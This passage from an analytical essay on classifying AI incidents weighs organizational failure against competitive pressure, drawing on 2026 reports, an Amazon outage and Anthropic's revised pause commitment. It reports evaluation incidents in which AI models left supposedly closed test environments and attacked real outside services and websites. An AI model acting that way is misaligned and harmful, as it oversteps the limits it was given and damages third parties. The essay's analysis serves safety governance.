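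Two other developers disclosed similar cases within a week. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that a Meta model exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service after Irregular accidentally left it connected. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to OpenAI's post, quoted in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026), an OpenAI model attacked a real website because its domain matched the name of a fictional target. One of Anthropic's incidents began with the same kind of coincidence.

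Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as affected clients, and Irregular declined to say whether there were others. TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026) also mentions Google's Gemini among the year's incidents, but doesn't connect it with Irregular, so it would be too early to count Google as a fourth affected client.

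None of these accounts describes anyone skipping a check to beat a rival. That supports treating organizational failure separately from racing, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. It is unclear why three competing developers relied on the same faulty set-up. They may have been in a hurry, or few contractors may be able to run such tests.

The companies may also have underestimated their models. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional scenarios can seem low-risk, and that developers must rethink such threats as models improve. If everyone's assumptions were out of date, careful companies under no competitive pressure could have made the same error.

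*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that the dynamics behind organizational drift also operate through safety processes, including model evaluations and simulated attacks on models. That fits these breaches, which occurred during evaluations meant to make models safer to release. But the paper bases its argument on three historical technological disasters, so it offers investigators a hypothesis about Irregular's clients, not direct evidence.

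Under the 2025 test, the breaches aren't structural, because Irregular could have prevented them by closing the connection. That is the right classification for anyone repairing that test environment, but a regulator might care more that one contractor's error affected three of the largest developers.

### A commitment that depends on rivals

Anthropic's change to its commitment to pause is more direct evidence of competition. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles risks from more capable models. It had previously promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

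As the racing argument predicts, a precaution that a developer would otherwise take depends on what its rivals are doing. The change also fits the reasoning behind the 2025 test, because if one company paused and the others carried on, total risk might fall very little.

But a changed policy isn't a harm, and nobody has traced an agent's actions to this change. Nothing connects it to the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July. A company can also cite its rivals to justify something it wanted to do anyway. And despite competition, Anthropic stopped narrower work on its own, halting all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began its review and found suspicious transcripts.

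### A class of its own or a second label

A taxonomy can have separate classes for competition and organizational failure, or it can classify each incident by its most immediate source and add a second label for the pressures behind it.

The second label has a clear advantage for counting. Suppose that each of 100 incidents involves a local fault, such as excessive access, and that competition demonstrably contributed to 40 of them. If each incident can have only one class, a coder who looks for the nearest cause will report no cases of competition, while one who looks for the earliest cause will report 40. With a second label, both can report 100 local faults and 40 cases to which competition contributed.

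But a blank label can mean either that investigators looked for a factor and did not find it or that they never looked. If they looked for competitive pressure in only 20 of the 100 incidents and found it in 8, it contributed to 40 percent of the cases they examined, but counting labels would give 8 percent. Coders therefore need to record "looked for and not found" separately from "not examined". The Amazon outage could fairly be labeled "suspected" for now, because reporters found pressure to use AI but not whether it affected the engineers' decisions.

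The label also needs a strict definition. Nearly every AI company has competitors, so a coder who only had to show that competition existed could apply the label to nearly every case. The label would be more informative if it required evidence that competitive pressure changed a decision, such as a message in which a manager cancels a review to meet a release date.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) suggests a way to look for less explicit evidence. It uses the term "structural misalignment" for cases where one part of the AI economy creates demands or risks that the other parts can't absorb, support or govern. A company can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If its agents go from making 40 changes a day to making 200 while its reviewers can check only 60, work has to wait or most changes go through unchecked. An investigator could find this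 mismatch in ordinary records even if nobody wrote that safety mattered less than speed.

Neither option settles what counts as one incident. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic counts three incidents, each with a different fictional scenario. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three in one automatically generated entry. The Record notes that Irregular never gave a total and used words such as "several" and "a handful". The sensible solution is to count the breaches separately and link them to their common cause. Otherwise, a contractor's repeated error can look like one small problem or several unrelated ones.

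A separate class has one advantage for choosing remedies: it draws attention to measures no single company can take. In TechRadar's interview, Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable recommends strict liability, security certification for agents, and insurers that refuse to cover companies without firm limits on what their agents can do. These measures would change incentives across the industry, whereas one company correcting its own permissions would not change the incentives of others.

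Each incident may then get only one kind of remedy. If the Amazon outage is classified as organizational failure, the company may add peer review without anyone questioning its adoption target. People may debate regulation for years if the outage is instead classified as an AI race, even though an engineer could have narrowed the permissions that afternoon. A second label makes it easier to pursue both remedies, provided that coders fill it in.

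Organizational failure should probably be a class of its own, with competition recorded as a second label. An organizational failure is often the most immediate cause that somebody can fix, like the open internet connection in Irregular's tests. Coders would have to apply a standard of ordinary care to guard against hindsight. Competition fits better as a second label because it usually leads to harm through an organizational failure.

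Some harms, such as the pile-up of messages in version 6 of the retention example, involve no local failure that the label could apply to. These cases still need a structural class, and the 2025 test identifies them well.

### Whether harm returns after a local fix

If a misconfigured role was the only cause of the outage at Amazon, correcting such roles and requiring peer review should prevent similar outages. But if the pressure to use AI was an important cause, similar failures should keep happening, perhaps in another department or in a different way.

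The company's later outages are weak evidence either way. In March 2026, Amazon said that only one of several recent failures of its retail website and app involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Staff may have relied on AI too much both in this case and in the December outage. But in the retail case no agent took the harmful action, and a new rule for the cloud division could hardly have protected the retail site.

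Amazon has since also changed some of the incentives. *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* (Tangermann) reports that the company gave in to employees who wanted OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had also revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasize results for customers over how much AI they use. A researcher with access to Amazon's records could compare outages before mandatory peer review, after it but under the old guidelines, and under the new guidelines.

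The comparison would have to use the rate of outages per change. If agents caused 4 outages in 10,000 changes before a fix and 8 in 40,000 afterwards, the number of outages doubled but the rate halved. Better models could also lower the rate, so the researcher would also need to study other companies that used similar models and kept their old incentives. If peer review alone brought the rate close to zero, competition could explain little of the remaining difference. If the rate fell only after the guidelines changed, the evidence that pressure was a cause would be much stronger.

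Tests of AI models allow a similar comparison. Irregular says it has fixed the fault, and developers now know that an agent in a supposedly closed test may reach real systems. A similar breach would be harder to blame on outdated assumptions, and investigators could check whether anyone had shortened the preparations to meet a release date. They would also have to consider causes unrelated to competition. Irregular maintains that models need internet access to have their cybersecurity abilities fully tested (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*), so some of the danger would remain even if developers stopped competing.

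The best test of why Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause would be a rule that bound all the leading developers equally. If Anthropic then restored its original promise, competition was probably the reason for the change. Otherwise, the company would need another explanation.
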